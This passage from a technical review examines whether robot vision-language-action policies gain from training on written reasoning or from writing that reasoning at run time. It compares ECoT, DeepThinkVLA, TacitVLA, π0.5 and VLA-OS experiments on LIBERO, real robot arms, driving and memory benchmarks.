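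In 468 trials that Ganai and colleagues ran on a real WidowX arm, none of the policies wrote any reasoning. Averaged over the nine tasks, the policy that had never trained on reasoning succeeded in 53% of trials, the one trained on all seven kinds of reasoning in 63%, and the one trained on text selected for how well it predicts the action in 80%. The 27-point gain of the selected-text policy over the policy without reasoning must come from training, because neither wrote reasoning during the trials.

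With the text switched on, the two reasoning policies did about equally well on familiar tasks, but in cluttered scenes with unfamiliar objects, performance dropped by 31% for the policy that wrote all seven kinds of text. That policy needed more than five seconds per step, compared with about three for the one with selected text. The delay often caused grasped objects to slip out of the gripper while the model was writing.

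### Correcting the text

A person watching a robot reach for the wrong object can see the mistake but not its cause. A written trace may show that the robot misjudged which side of the gripper the mushroom was on, or that it skipped a step of the plan. Zawalski and colleagues report that ECoT makes it easier for people to interpret a policy's failures and to correct its behavior in natural language. A person makes a correction by replacing the model's text *r* with a better text *r*′, and the policy then draws its action from p(*a* | *ℓ*, *o*, *r*′) without retraining.

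The information argument does not apply to this use of text, because the person adds information that the policy had missed, as the simulator's solver did in the HyT experiments.

Lin and colleagues tested conversation with a robot on the hotpot and cocktail tasks. When a person asked for another vegetable, OneTwoVLA asked which of three the person wanted. When a person rejected the orange vodka, the robot put it down and fetched the lemon vodka. OneTwoVLA handled all 20 such exchanges, compared with 13 of 20 for the two-model system, which often lost track of what it was doing. For example, the two-model system picked up the lemon vodka and then failed to continue with the cocktail. Lin and colleagues left π0 out because it can't produce language, so the experiment compares two systems that do and doesn't measure how much producing language helps.

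People could also correct a robot that writes out no reasoning most of the time, although they would have to diagnose its mistakes from its movements. HyT, for instance, can follow text supplied from outside in one mode and act without writing in another. In OneTwoVLA, the person's words go into the instruction rather than into the reasoning. Correcting a robot's written reasoning also doesn't help if the policy doesn't act on the corrected text.

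### Training the reasoning by reinforcement

Supervised training teaches a policy to imitate reasoning labels, but the loss doesn't reward text for being useful. Reinforcement learning can reward useful text, at least in principle. The robot attempts a task many times, and training makes the choices from successful attempts more likely. If the policy writes before it acts, those choices include its words, so it can discover plans that no annotator wrote down. *VLA-Thinker* (2026) takes this approach with a model that can also look at the image again while reasoning. Yin and colleagues provide more informative tests because they measured what happens when the text is removed from their policy.

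The DeepThinkVLA researchers first trained π0-FAST, a relative of π0 that outputs actions as tokens, to write reasoning and then its action one token at a time. Its LIBERO score fell from 85.5% to 81.3%, and each decision took four times as long. They blame the decoding, because words depend on the words before them but the numbers that describe a movement are better chosen together. DeepThinkVLA itself, a 2.9-billion-parameter model, therefore writes its reasoning one token at a time and then predicts all 70 numbers of an action chunk in a single pass. After supervised training on 273,465 labeled images from LIBERO, it scored 96.8%. The same design without reasoning scored 92.7%, so much of the improvement over π0-FAST came from the new decoder. Run-time reasoning may thus have looked worse in some earlier models than it needed to because of how they decoded actions.

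In the reinforcement stage, the policy makes a group of attempts at the same task. An attempt earns a reward for success and a small one for text in the correct format, but nothing for what the text says. Each attempt *i* then receives a score relative to its group:

*A*ᵢ = (*R*ᵢ − mean of *R*) / standard deviation of *R*

If two of eight attempts succeed and the format reward is the same for all, each success scores about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. Training uses this one score to raise or lower the probability of every token in an attempt, whether the token is a word or part of a movement. The method's weak point is that text from a successful attempt becomes more likely even if it had no influence on the movement.

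Yin and colleagues tested three policies on ordinary LIBERO tasks: the full DeepThinkVLA, the same model with placeholders in place of its reasoning text, and a version trained without reasoning. Comparing the three makes it possible to separate gains due to training on reasoning from gains due to thinking at inference time. The team also ran a harder test that restricted the arm's joints, so the robot had to reach the same goals by different movements.

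| Success rate (%) | Never trained on reasoning | Trained on it, text masked | Trained on it, text written |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, before reinforcement | 92.7 | 96.4 | 96.8 |
| LIBERO, after reinforcement | 93.8 | 96.5 | 97.0 |
| Restricted joints, before reinforcement | – | 60.5 | 64.8 |
| Restricted joints, after reinforcement | – | 68.8 | 72.6 |

On ordinary LIBERO, training on the text adds 3.7 points before reinforcement learning and 2.7 after, while reading it at run time adds half a point or less. This is weak support for run-time reasoning, which the paper sets out to defend, although scores this close to the maximum leave little room for a difference. Yin and colleagues reply that the image and instruction are enough for familiar tasks, and that the text matters when they are not enough. The test with restricted joints supports them. Reading the text adds about 4 points there,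 more than chance would explain if the test used as many trials as the ordinary one. But the masked policy had learned to act with the text present, so some of the gap may come from its lack of practice without it.

Replacing the text with random content lowered the average on ordinary LIBERO from 96.8% to 85.1%. Most of the drop came from the suite with varied goals, where success fell from 96.8% to 60.2%. The action computation clearly uses the text, but the test doesn't show that the policy needs it, because random text could mislead a policy that would succeed with no text at all.

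Yin and colleagues' claim about reinforcement learning is harder to accept. They argue that supervised training produces text with no real influence on the action and that only reinforcement connects the two. Their main evidence is that restricting the joints lowered DeepThinkVLA's score by 32.0 points before reinforcement but only 24.4 points afterward. The same restriction lowered the score of π0-FAST, which does not reason, by 31.6 points. But in the restricted test, masking DeepThinkVLA's text lowered its score by 4.3 points before reinforcement and 3.8 after, so the policy relied on its text no more than it had before. Reinforcement raised the score by 8.3 points with the text masked and 7.8 points with the text available, so almost none of its benefit depended on the text.

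On RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated benchmark with two arms and longer tasks, reinforcement learning raised the success rate from 52.5% to 59.3%. On LIBERO-Plus it made almost no difference (79.0% before, 79.1% after). Yin and colleagues did not report results with the text masked on either benchmark, so the RoboTwin gain could have come from better movements alone. They did not use reinforcement learning for their real-robot trials because they considered the necessary trial and error unsafe. The real robot succeeded in 45% of trials across three tasks, but they did not compare it with a policy that doesn't reason.

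## What happens when a trained policy stops writing its reasoning

The quickest way to test whether a robot needs its reasoning text is to stop a policy that normally writes it from doing so, then measure its success rate again. When Yin and colleagues did this with DeepThinkVLA, its success rate on ordinary LIBERO tasks fell by half a percentage point or less. Later tests of the same model gave similar results. *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) reports success in 93.0% of LIBERO trials with the reasoning and 92.7% with an empty text in its place. With noise added to the camera images, the rates were 92.7% and 91.2%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In *When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026), DeepThinkVLA succeeded in 91 of 100 simulated episodes with no text, and in 89 of the same 100 when it received correct reasoning from outside.

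These results show that DeepThinkVLA doesn't need to write its reasoning on such tasks. They don't show that it gained anything from learning to write it, because a policy that had ignored its reasoning labels from the start would also pass the test. To measure any such gain, researchers need to compare policies that differ in what they learned from the reasoning text, including one trained without it.

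### Three explanations and the recipes that isolate them

Chen and colleagues started with three explanations of why ECoT helps. To distinguish between them, they trained a set of policies with simpler recipes of their own, which they call ECoT-Lite.

One explanation is that learning to write the text improves the backbone's representations. If that is the main benefit, the robot should perform about as well without writing anything at run time. Two of the recipes test this by training the model on both text and actions, but never on basing an action on the text. In reasoning pre-training, the model first learns only to write the reasoning for each image and then learns only to produce actions. In reasoning co-training, it learns both at once, with half of each batch pairing images with text and the other half pairing images with actions.

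Reasoning dropout is closer to ordinary ECoT. The model learns to predict the reasoning text and then the action, but training deletes a random number of reasoning steps, from none to all, in each example. If the seven fields in the LIBERO labels count as seven steps, about one labeled example in eight has no text left. At run time, the same weights work with or without text, because researchers can start the model's output at either the reasoning marker or the action marker. Starting at the action marker makes the model produce the movement directly.

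Another explanation is that the text makes learning easier by acting as a curriculum. A model that sees "move left" can soon learn which motor commands go with those words, and then learn the harder mapping from images to commands. Without this help, it may just memorize the demonstrations. The training method based on this idea is reasoning scaffolding, which is the same as dropout except that the model is never trained to predict the text. It receives the text as input while it learns to act, and acts without it at run time.

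Extra computation is the remaining explanation. To test it, Chen and colleagues replaced the reasoning in each training example with between 50 and 350 copies of a meaningless token (a space followed by a period). At run time, the policy received 100, 200 or 300 of these "thinking tokens" before producing its action.

The simulated tests used MiniVLA, a 1-billion-parameter model, on the LIBERO-90 tasks. The researchers ran the tasks in their standard form, then with objects starting partly outside their usual range, and then with one or two irrelevant objects added as well. Each policy attempted each task 50 times in each version, always from the same set of starting positions. This made 13,500 trials for each of nine conditions, or 121,500 in total.

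### Learning to write the text and learning to use it

The table gives success rates in percent. Only full ECoT writes reasoning at run time.

| Policy | Standard tasks | Objects moved | Objects moved and distractors added | Average (± standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard VLA, no reasoning | 82.0 | 61.4 | 58.9 | 67.4 ± 0.40 |
| Full ECoT | 90.8 | 70.8 | 68.2 | 76.6 ± 0.36 |
| Reasoning dropout, text off | 89.4 | 70.8 | 69.1 | 76.4 ± 0.37 |
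| Reasoning pre-training | 87.1 | 67.6 | 63.9 | 72.8 ± 0.38 |
| Reasoning scaffolding | 84.1 | 65.4 | 61.3 | 70.3 ± 0.39 |
| Reasoning co-training | 84.2 | 63.1 | 60.5 | 69.3 ± 0.40 |
| 100 thinking tokens | 79.5 | 58.3 | 54.0 | 63.9 ± 0.41 |
| 200 thinking tokens | 79.8 | 56.8 | 54.4 | 63.7 ± 0.41 |
| 300 thinking tokens | 78.9 | 57.2 | 54.0 | 63.4 ± 0.41 |

With dropout as the supervision-only policy, training on the reasoning text accounts for 9.0 points of ECoT's 9.2-point gain, and writing the text at run time accounts for the other 0.2. The standard errors reflect chance variation between trials but not between training runs, so differences of about a point mean little. Even so, ECoT's lead over dropout is small on the standard tasks and disappears on the harder versions.

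The other recipes help show what the training must include. Co-training, which teaches the model to write the text but not to act on it, adds 1.9 points to the standard VLA's score. Scaffolding adds 2.9 by teaching the model only to act on the text. Dropout teaches both and adds 9.0, nearly twice the sum of the other two gains. Scaffolding and dropout differ only in whether the model learns to predict the text, so 6.1 points of dropout's gain depend on learning to predict it. Mazzaglia and colleagues had guessed the same about HyT, where the policy also learns to write text and act on it.

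The 5.4-point gain from pre-training is harder to explain because pre-training, like co-training, never puts text and action in the same example. Chen and colleagues suggest that a co-trained model learns to describe scenes and to act with largely separate parameters. On their account, by the time it can describe the scene well, it has already learned a poor mapping from images to movements. A model that learns to write first must instead learn to act using parameters that already encode the scene. They think a larger reasoning dataset might force the two tasks to share more parameters and so make co-training effective. They did not examine the networks' internals to check any of this.

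Pre-training involved more training, with 100,000 steps on text before the 200,000 on actions, but this is unlikely to fully explain why it won. Co-training used batches twice as large, so the model saw as much text and as many actions as the ECoT policy did. Chen and colleagues also found that some policies did almost as well after 100,000 steps as after 200,000.

The thinking tokens lowered the average by 3.8 points, and adding more of them didn't help. Chen and colleagues conclude that MiniVLA isn't limited by a lack of computing capacity. The model's small size makes this result more convincing, since a small model should run short of capacity first. But the test covers only part of the computation argument, because thinking tokens are filler and can't store intermediate results as real text can.

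### The same recipes on a real robot

Chen and colleagues repeated the two most successful recipes on a real WidowX arm, using OpenVLA and the BridgeData V2 demonstrations. They tested four policies, each with 111 attempts. The table pools their twelve tasks into five groups. The number of attempts in each group is calculated from the reported percentages.

| Tasks | Attempts per policy | Standard VLA | Dropout, text off | Pre-training | Full ECoT |
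|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 30 | 73% | 70% | 90% | 90% |
| Familiar but harder, such as picking among green objects | 14 | 57% | 64% | 50% | 79% |
| Target placed high up | 12 | 8% | 25% | 33% | 58% |
| Left and right | 28 | 71% | 82% | 89% | 82% |
| Unfamiliar objects | 27 | 19% | 41% | 52% | 67% |
| All (± standard error) | 111 | 50.5 ± 4.7% | 60.4 ± 4.6% | 69.4 ± 4.4% | 77.5 ± 4.0% |

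Here the text does seem to matter at run time. Full ECoT beats the dropout policy by 17 points, almost three standard errors of the difference. With the text off, the robot mostly failed by picking up the wrong object or hitting an obstacle. In two of Chen and colleagues' examples, the target is an unfamiliar object, which the policy correctly boxes and grasps with the text on but fails to grasp with it off. In another, the arm hits a platform and a pot with the text off, but lifts high enough to clear them with it on. One would expect a bounding box or a reason for the next movement to prevent such mistakes, though a few chosen examples can't show that the words caused the better movement.

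The measured benefit of writing out reasoning at run time depends heavily on which policy serves as the comparison. ECoT scores 27 points higher than the standard VLA. Comparing ECoT with the dropout policy attributes 10 of those points to training and 17 to writing out reasoning, while comparing it with the pre-training policy attributes 19 to training and 8 to writing. Those 8 points amount to nine attempts, a difference that chance could explain. Six of the nine come from a single task, reaching for a ketchup bottle, a wrench or a mallet, at which the pre-training policy failed every time. When the robot had to pick up and place unfamiliar objects, the pre-training policy succeeded in 14 of 18 attempts and ECoT in 12.

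The dropout policy also has a different origin from its LIBERO counterpart. Instead of training one for the experiment, Chen and colleagues used the ECoT policy that Zawalski and colleagues had released, after finding that it could act with its text off. Its training had partly prepared it for this, because many moments in the BridgeData recordings had no reasoning labels. Full ECoT appears to be the same policy with the text on, so the comparison is well matched in its weights. However, the missing labels were a haphazard substitute for deliberately training the policy to act without reasoning.

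Results on the familiar tasks suggest that the lack of practice mattered. With its text off, the released policy did no better on them than the standard VLA, which had never seen reasoning. The pre-training policy also wrote nothing, but it matched ECoT at 90%. A robot could evidently do these tasks well without writing, so the dropout policy's 70% probably reflects how it had learned to act more than any need for text. With 30 attempts per policy, this evidence is tentative.

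Chen and colleagues recommend full ECoT when success matters more than speed. Otherwise, they suggest dropout for narrow sets of tasks and pre-training for varied ones. Another advantage of pre-training is that the reasoning labels and robot actions can come from different recordings.

### Whether narrow tasks are easier to internalize

Chen and colleagues suspect that differences in the variety of training data explain why dropping the text did not hurt performance on LIBERO-90 but lowered it by 17 points on the real robot. LIBERO-90 has only 90 tasks, compared with thousands in BridgeData, and for any one task the plan, subtasks and object names hardly change. A network can memorize them, after which writing them out doesn't help.

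Some of their results fit this explanation. Moving the objects on LIBERO-90 lowered every policy's score by around 20 points, but writing the reasoning still gave no advantage, so difficulty alone does not make the text useful. The object positions were new, but the model had already memorized the plans and names. On the real robot, the text made no difference to tasks involving left and right. Chen and colleagues note that the instructions in BridgeData often use those words, so a policy has many chances to learn them.

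However, the LIBERO-90 and real-robot experiments differ in much more than the variety of tasks. The simulated policy has 1 billion parameters and produces ten movements at a time, while the real-robot policy has 7 billion and produces one. The simulated policy was trained with deliberate dropout, and the real-robot policy with the gaps that already existed in its labels. Any of these differences could contribute to the 17-point difference.

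Evidence from other models is mixed. DeepThinkVLA trained on a narrow set of LIBERO tasks, but masking its text lowered its score by about 4 points when Yin and colleagues restricted the robot's joints. Narrow training data therefore doesn't guarantee that a policy can do without its text, at least when the test requires unfamiliar movements. *nuReasoning* (2026) covers rare driving situations, which are not a narrow domain. A driving model that planned without writing scored 70.9 on one measure of planning, while a separately trained version that wrote and read its reasoning scored 70.2 and took more than eight times as long.

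A direct test would be to train one model on 90 tasks, then on several hundred, then on thousands, with the same dropout each time, and evaluate each version with its written reasoning switched off. Without such a test, the explanation is plausible but unproven. It is also unclear how a developer could tell in advance whether a set of tasks is narrow enough.

### Subtasks in unfamiliar homes

*π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar comparison in a much less controlled setting. Two-armed robots on wheels tidy kitchens and bedrooms that do not appear in the training data. The model, π0.5, is a successor to π0. It receives an instruction such as "clean the bedroom", writes a subtask such as "pick up the pillow", and computes an action chunk from that subtask. Unlike the labels for ECoT, the subtask labels came from human annotators.

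The experiment took place in mock homes and covered four tasks: putting dishes in a sink, putting an item in a drawer, putting laundry in a basket and making a bed. Each policy made about ten attempts at each task and earned points for the steps it completed. In the dishes task, for example, it could earn one point for each of four items it picked up and one for each it placed in the sink. The researchers alternated between policies so that changes in the surroundings would affect all of them.

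Three of the policies are the ones needed for the two subtractions. The full π0.5 writes subtasks and acts on them. An "implicit" version had the same training, including subtask prediction, but at run time it receives the overall instruction directly and writes nothing. The third version was trained without subtask data and writes no subtasks at run time.

The full model did best, and the implicit version came second. The version never trained on subtasks did significantly worse. Black and colleagues conclude that writing the subtask helps, but that much of the benefit comes from including subtask prediction in the training mixture. They do not call the gap between the top two models significant, and with about 40 attempts per policy, a small difference would be hard to distinguish from chance.

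The implicit version also had a handicap. In the full model's design, the action depends on the camera images, the state of the robot and the subtask, but not on the overall instruction:

p(*a*, subtask | *o*, *ℓ*) = p(*a* | *o*, subtask) · p(subtask | *o*, *ℓ*)

To switch off the writing, the researchers gave the action computation the overall instruction in place of the subtask. A system that usually receives "pick up the pillow" now has to work from "clean the bedroom". Lu and colleagues object that this removes the text from a model trained to depend on it. The gap between the full and implicit versions may therefore overstate the value of writing. The same handicap makes the implicit version's second place more impressive, which strengthens the case that training matters.

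Black and colleagues also varied the source of the subtasks. The robot did worst when GPT-4, a general language model from OpenAI, chose them from a list of common labels. Leaving out recordings in which experts had talked the robot through tasks step by step also made the subtasks worse. In both cases, the robot did worse with subtasks than the implicit version did without them. This fits the earlier calculation that reading a plan helps only if the plan is right often enough. The robot also did worse when a person chose the subtasks than when the full model did, so even sensible instructions may not be the ones a particular policy carries out best.

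### When writing the plan makes a policy worse

If poor subtasks can hurt π0.5, a weak planner might make writing out reasoning harmful in general. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found roughly that in *VLA-OS*. They trained a family of policies, built around a language model with 0.5 billion parameters, on ten long LIBERO tasks with 50 demonstrations each. None of the policies had trained on robot data before. Small extra networks called planning heads read the backbone's representation and produce a plan.

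In "implicit planning", the planning head only provides an auxiliary loss, and the robot never runs it. In "explicit planning", the robot produces the plan first, and the network that computes the action takes the planning head's internal representation as input. The two designs are trained separately, so each policy runs the way it was trained.

The policy succeeded in 66.0% of trials without any planning, 68.0% with implicit planning in words, and 60.5% with explicit planning in words. Gao and colleagues also tried plans made of image locations or pictures of the goal, and combinations of these with words. In all seven variants, the implicit policy beat the baseline, and it beat its explicit counterpart by 5 to 24 points. The 2-point gain from implicit planning in words alone could be chance, but most of the losses from explicit planning are too large for that.

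Their explanation is that errors build up. A plan takes about 2,000 tokens and an action only 8, so writing the plan adds many chances for error before the robot moves. The action network receives the image only through the backbone and the planning head, and they think this leaves it unable to detect a bad plan. A design with a separate action model, which receives its own image features, could correct for the same type of flawed plan. They also tested the implicit version's planning and found that its plans in words were right at 79% of the points where a new subtask began.

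This is good evidence that learning to plan can improve a policy even if reading its own plans makes it worse. The evidence is weaker for larger models, because the backbone is a fourteenth the size of OpenVLA and each planning head is only about 5% the size of the backbone. Zawalski and colleagues' ECoT policy writes its text with an entire 7-billion-parameter model, and writing that text clearly makes it perform better than a standard VLA.

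The best implicit design combined words with a picture of the goal. It beat the policy without planning on all six benchmarks Gao and colleagues tried, by 1.3 to 7.3 points. But in a test with altered colors, lighting, objects and camera positions, the two scored 6.2% and 6.1%. Both failed at nearly everything, so the test can't show much, but it gives no sign that learning to plan made the policy more robust.

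### What switching off the text can measure

The training objective shows why a policy may fail when its text disappears. Let *c* be the instruction and image, and let *d* be the share of training examples without text. If each example has either all of its text or none, the average loss is

L = (1 − *d*) · [−log p(*r* | *c*) − log p(*a* | *c*, *r*)] + *d* · [−log p(*a* | *c*)]

The last term trains the policy to act without writing its reasoning first. In an ordinary ECoT policy with a complete set of labels, *d* is zero and the term vanishes, so nothing in training determines what the policy does when the reasoning text is missing.

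Ganai and colleagues ran into this problem when they suppressed their manipulation policies' text with a prompt tag that calls for an immediate action. Policies trained with some of their reasoning missing could respond to the tag without further training, but the policy that had always trained on all seven kinds of reasoning needed additional training on examples without text. With the text off for both, a policy trained on selected text beat the one trained on all seven kinds. That lead may not all come from better text, because the two policies also learned to act without text in different ways.

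Raising *d* fixes the lack of practice, but it also gives the model fewer complete texts to learn from and less practice in acting on them. It may also help by discouraging the model from relying on any one line of the text. *Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* (2026), which describes ERVLA, recommends dropout partly for this reason. ERVLA's training tags each example as with or without reasoning, which is meant to make the model depend less on visible text and less vulnerable to errors in the labels.

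Full ECoT and the dropout policy differ both in their training and in whether they write their reasoning, so comparing their LIBERO-90 scores doesn't isolate the effect of the text. If dropout raised the score by 3 points and switching off the text lowered it by 3, the policies would score the same and the text would appear useless. Testing the dropout policy with the text on and off would avoid this problem. Chen and colleagues state that this policy performed best on LIBERO-90 whether or not it wrote its reasoning, but the nine conditions in their 121,500 trials include it only with the text off, so the size of any difference is unknown.

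A policy trained to act with its reasoning text present can score lower without the text because it hasn't practiced acting that way. Lack of practice is unlikely to raise the score, so a result of no loss is more trustworthy than a large loss. DeepThinkVLA's steady performance on ordinary LIBERO tasks is therefore good evidence that it doesn't need its text there. The 17-point loss on the real robot is better read as an upper estimate of what the text contributed for that policy.

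Training a separate policy for each condition, as in *VLA-OS* and the driving comparison, avoids the problem of missing practice. Researchers then have to make sure the policies differ in nothing else, which is why Lu and colleagues use an attention mask.

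## What happens when actions cannot read the reasoning

Lu and colleagues, a team at NVIDIA and several universities, asked whether a robot policy has to use its reasoning text when choosing the current action, or whether learning to generate that text is enough. For each of four benchmarks, they trained a no-reasoning policy, an explicit-reasoning policy and TacitVLA, which learns to write the same text but can't use it to compute the current action. TacitVLA scored about as well as the explicit-reasoning policy on all four benchmarks, and on LIBERO it took less than a third as long per decision. The evidence is much stronger for some of the benchmarks than for others.

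### One training sequence and two masks

Each training example is a sequence with four parts. It begins with the context, which holds the instruction, the camera images and the robot's state. The reasoning text comes next, followed by the demonstrated movements in the form of tokens. The last part consists of positions where the action expert computes the same movements as real numbers. The backbone learns to predict the two middle parts one token at a time, and the action expert learns by flow matching. One loss covers both:

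L = L_flow(*a*) + λ · L_token(*r*, *ã*)

*a* is the action chunk, *ã* is the same chunk as tokens, and *r* is the reasoning text. The weight λ, which is 0.1 on LIBERO, sets how much the token predictions count. Predicting the actions as tokens speeds up training, but the robot executes only what the action expert produces. The no-reasoning policy trains with the same loss, without *r*.

The attention mask determines what each part of the sequence can draw on:

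| Part of the sequence | Context | Reasoning text | Movements as tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning text | yes | earlier words only | no |
| Movements as tokens | yes | yes | earlier tokens only |
| Action expert, explicit-reasoning policy | yes | yes | no |
| Action expert, TacitVLA | yes | no | no |

The explicit-reasoning policy and TacitVLA differ in only one cell of this table. The explicit-reasoning policy learns p(*a* | *c*, *r*), the probability of action *a* given context *c* and reasoning *r*, while TacitVLA learns p(*a* | *c*). Both use the same demonstrations, labels, prompts, optimizer and number of training steps.

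TacitVLA's mask provides a cleaner test than switching off a trained policy's text, as Black and colleagues did with π0.5. TacitVLA's action expert never had access to the text, so it works on the robot exactly as it did in training. The mask also leaves every label in place, unlike reasoning dropout.

One remaining difference between training and use is that the explicit-reasoning policy's action expert receives the annotators' text during training but the policy's own text, which is sometimes wrong, at run time. The comparison therefore measures the value of the text the policy can generate, which is what matters for a working robot.

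TacitVLA also learns more than how to write reasoning text. Its backbone can read that text when it predicts the tokenized movements, so it practices basing movements on reasoning, even though the action expert doesn't. This may matter because in the ECoT-Lite experiments on LIBERO-90, learning both to write the text and to act on it raised success far more than learning only to write it. Lu and colleagues did not train a version in which the tokenized movements are also cut off from the text, so the first subtraction gives the combined value of both kinds of learning.

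### The subtraction on altered LIBERO tasks

For LIBERO, Lu and colleagues trained a model with 2.5 billion parameters, whose action expert started from random weights, on 1,817 demonstrations. Of these, 1,616 carried the reasoning labels that Yin and colleagues had made for DeepThinkVLA. A typical label describes the objects' positions and states, then names the next step. Lu and colleagues tested the policies on the ordinary LIBERO tasks and on LIBERO-Plus.

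On LIBERO-Plus, the no-reasoning policy succeeded in 67.6% of cases, TacitVLA in 72.9% and the explicit-reasoning policy in 73.5%. The two subtractions are

72.9 − 67.6 = 5.3 points from learning to produce the text

73.5 − 72.9 = 0.6 points from reading it at run time

Training thus accounts for 5.3 of the 5.9 points, or about 90% of the gain. The no-reasoning policy is a reasonable but slightly weak baseline. Lu and colleagues cite two policies of similar size, trained by other groups without reasoning text, that scored 68.8% and 69.0%. Compared with the 69.0% policy, the gain from training would be 3.9 points, though both policies also differ from TacitVLA in other ways.

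The ordinary LIBERO tasks add little evidence because the no-reasoning policy already succeeds in 98.5% of trials, compared with 98.6% for TacitVLA and 98.1% for the explicit-reasoning policy. The largest difference, half a point, is ten trials out of 2,000, so there is no meaningful gain to attribute to either training on the reasoning or reading it at inference time.

TacitVLA and the explicit-reasoning policy nearly tie on LIBERO-Plus overall, but their scores differ more on some kinds of change. The table shows success rates in percent for five of the seven kinds. On the other two, the policies scored within 1.2 points of each other.

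| What changed | Cases | No reasoning | TacitVLA | Explicit reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot's starting position | 1,550 | 59.7 | 69.9 | 71.1 |
| Camera viewpoint | 1,599 | 41.0 | 42.2 | 51.5 |
| Sensor noise | 1,601 | 51.7 | 60.0 | 51.1 |
| Background | 1,076 | 92.9 | 98.0 | 97.2 |
| Lighting | 1,142 | 94.0 | 95.4 | 96.8 |
| All seven kinds | 10,030 | 67.6 | 72.9 | 73.5 |

With a moved camera, nearly all of the gain appears only in the explicit-reasoning policy, which reads its own text. With noisy images, TacitVLA gains 8.3 points over the baseline and the explicit-reasoning policy gains nothing. The two policies differ by about 9 points in each condition, but in opposite directions and over almost the same number of cases, so the differences cancel out in the total.

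Repeating the evaluation changed these scores by only about a point, so chance variation between trials can't explain the gaps. Perhaps describing the scene in words helps when the view is unfamiliar but misleads the model when the image is too noisy to describe correctly. But DeepThinkVLA, which learned from the same labels, did no worse with its text than without it on images with added noise. The two networks were trained separately, so they may instead have happened to become robust to different things. Training each version several times would show which explanation is right, but Lu and colleagues report one LIBERO training run per version. For the other five kinds of change, the conclusion that reading the reasoning adds little seems well supported.

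### Driving

The driving policies have 3.9 billion parameters and use two front cameras to plan the car's path for the next 6.4 seconds. They learned from 3.8 million recorded events, each with a sentence on what the car should do and why, such as slowing down for a vehicle crossing ahead. Lu and colleagues first compared the planned paths with those human drivers took in 1,434 recordings from outside the training data. Each policy proposed six paths per recording, and only the closest one counted. The average error was 1.166 meters without reasoning, 1.140 with explicit reasoning and 1.116 for TacitVLA.

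A simulator is a more informative test than a recording because the scene responds to what the policy does, so even a small mistake can affect what follows. Each policy drove through 441 reconstructed scenes three times, for 20 seconds at a time. In the table, the ± figures are standard deviations over the three runs, and an infraction is either an at-fault collision or a departure from the road.

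| Measure | No reasoning | TacitVLA | Explicit reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene score (%) | 46.4 ± 2.2 | 52.5 ± 0.3 | 52.3 ± 1.4 |
| Scenes passed (%) | 50.1 ± 2.2 | 55.8 ± 0.0 | 56.4 ± 1.5 |
| At-fault collisions (%) | 6.9 ± 1.6 | 6.7 ± 0.3 | 5.5 ± 0.5 |
| Off-road (%) | 9.5 ± 0.5 | 10.0 ± 0.9 | 9.0 ± 0.1 |
| Kilometers per infraction | 0.87 ± 0.08 | 0.87 ± 0.08 | 1.01 ± 0.03 |

On the scene score, learning to produce the text adds 6.1 points (52.5 − 46.4), and the spreads are small enough to make that gain believable. Reading the text changes the score by −0.2 (52.3 − 52.5), which is indistinguishable from zero, so by this measure the whole benefit comes from training.

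On safety, however, TacitVLA drives exactly as far between infractions as the baseline, which never saw reasoning text, and only the explicit-reasoning policy does better. The pattern is similar for at-fault collisions, where TacitVLA improves on the baseline by 0.2 points, or about one scene in 441. Lu and colleagues write that both reasoning policies cause fewer at-fault collisions. This is true of the averages, but TacitVLA's improvement is far smaller than the baseline's spread of 1.6 points.

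It is uncertain whether the explicit-reasoning policy is safer than TacitVLA. Its at-fault collision rate is 1.2 points lower, a gap more than twice the spread of either policy across runs, so the difference may well be real. But it amounts to about five scenes per run, and because all three runs used the same scenes and trained networks, the spreads don't include variation from the choice of scenes or from training. The distance figure isn't independent support, because it counts the same collisions along with off-road events. When collisions caused by other vehicles are included, TacitVLA has the lowest rate of the three policies, at 15.6% compared with 16.9% for the explicit-reasoning policy. The no-reasoning policy's collision rate varied too much between runs to separate it from either of the others.

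Still, the safety figures deserve at least as much attention as the scene score. The test scenes come from a public competition, and NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* says the competition is meant to measure how long a model can drive without at-fault incidents. Distance per infraction is the closest measure of that in the table. Learning from the text without reading it improved neither distance per infraction nor the off-road rate.

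The scene score and the pass rate may also be flawed. According to NVIDIA's *AlpaSim E2E Closed Loop Challenge* (2026), the organizers corrected their scoring on October 22, 2026, because it had wrongly failed some cars for leaving their lateral corridor, and then re-scored the official entries. The TacitVLA paper appeared earlier that month, and it is unclear whether the error affected its results. Any false failures would presumably have lowered the pass rates of all three policies without changing the collision counts.

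### A written ledger of past subtasks

The other two benchmarks test memory, and here TacitVLA does write text while the robot works. After each decision, the policy adds the name of the current subtask to a list that Lu and colleagues call a ledger. With *M*ₜ for the ledger at decision *t* and *r*ₜ for the new subtask,

*M*ₜ₊₁ = *M*ₜ followed by *r*ₜ

Both reasoning policies read the ledger, *M*ₜ, before every action. The explicit-reasoning policy first writes *r*ₜ, then computes its action from both *M*ₜ and *r*ₜ. TacitVLA computes its action from *M*ₜ alone and writes *r*ₜ while the arm is moving, so the new entry is available for the next decision.

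*RMBench* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), one of the two benchmarks, consists of simulated tasks for a two-armed robot. It rates each task by the smallest number of past observations a policy must keep to act optimally. Lu and colleagues used the four tasks that need two or more. In Press Button, for example, the robot sees two numbers, presses the left button as many times as the first number and the middle button as many times as the second, and then presses the right button to confirm. The current image doesn't show how many presses the robot has made.

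Lu and colleagues trained a separate policy for each task on 50 demonstrations and tested it on 100 cases. The table gives success rates in percent.

| RMBench task | No reasoning, no ledger | TacitVLA | Explicit reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks Ranking Try (reorder blocks until the order is right) | 94.3 | 94.7 | 94.3 |
| Battery Try (try batteries until both fit) | 42.0 | 43.0 | 42.3 |
| Cover Blocks (cover blocks, then uncover them by color) | 97.7 | 98.0 | 98.0 |
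| Press Button | 7.7 | 74.3 | 73.3 |
| Mean | 60.4 | 77.5 | 77.0 |

TacitVLA outperforms the no-reasoning policy by 17.1 points, the largest gain in the study. But the no-reasoning policy lacks both the ledger and the training on text, so this difference no longer isolates what the policy learned from the labels. Press Button alone accounts for 16.7 of the 17.1 points. On each of the other three tasks, training on subtask text and reading the ledger together add a point or less. Scores on two of those tasks are already close to the maximum, but Battery Try shows no improvement despite having plenty of room for it.

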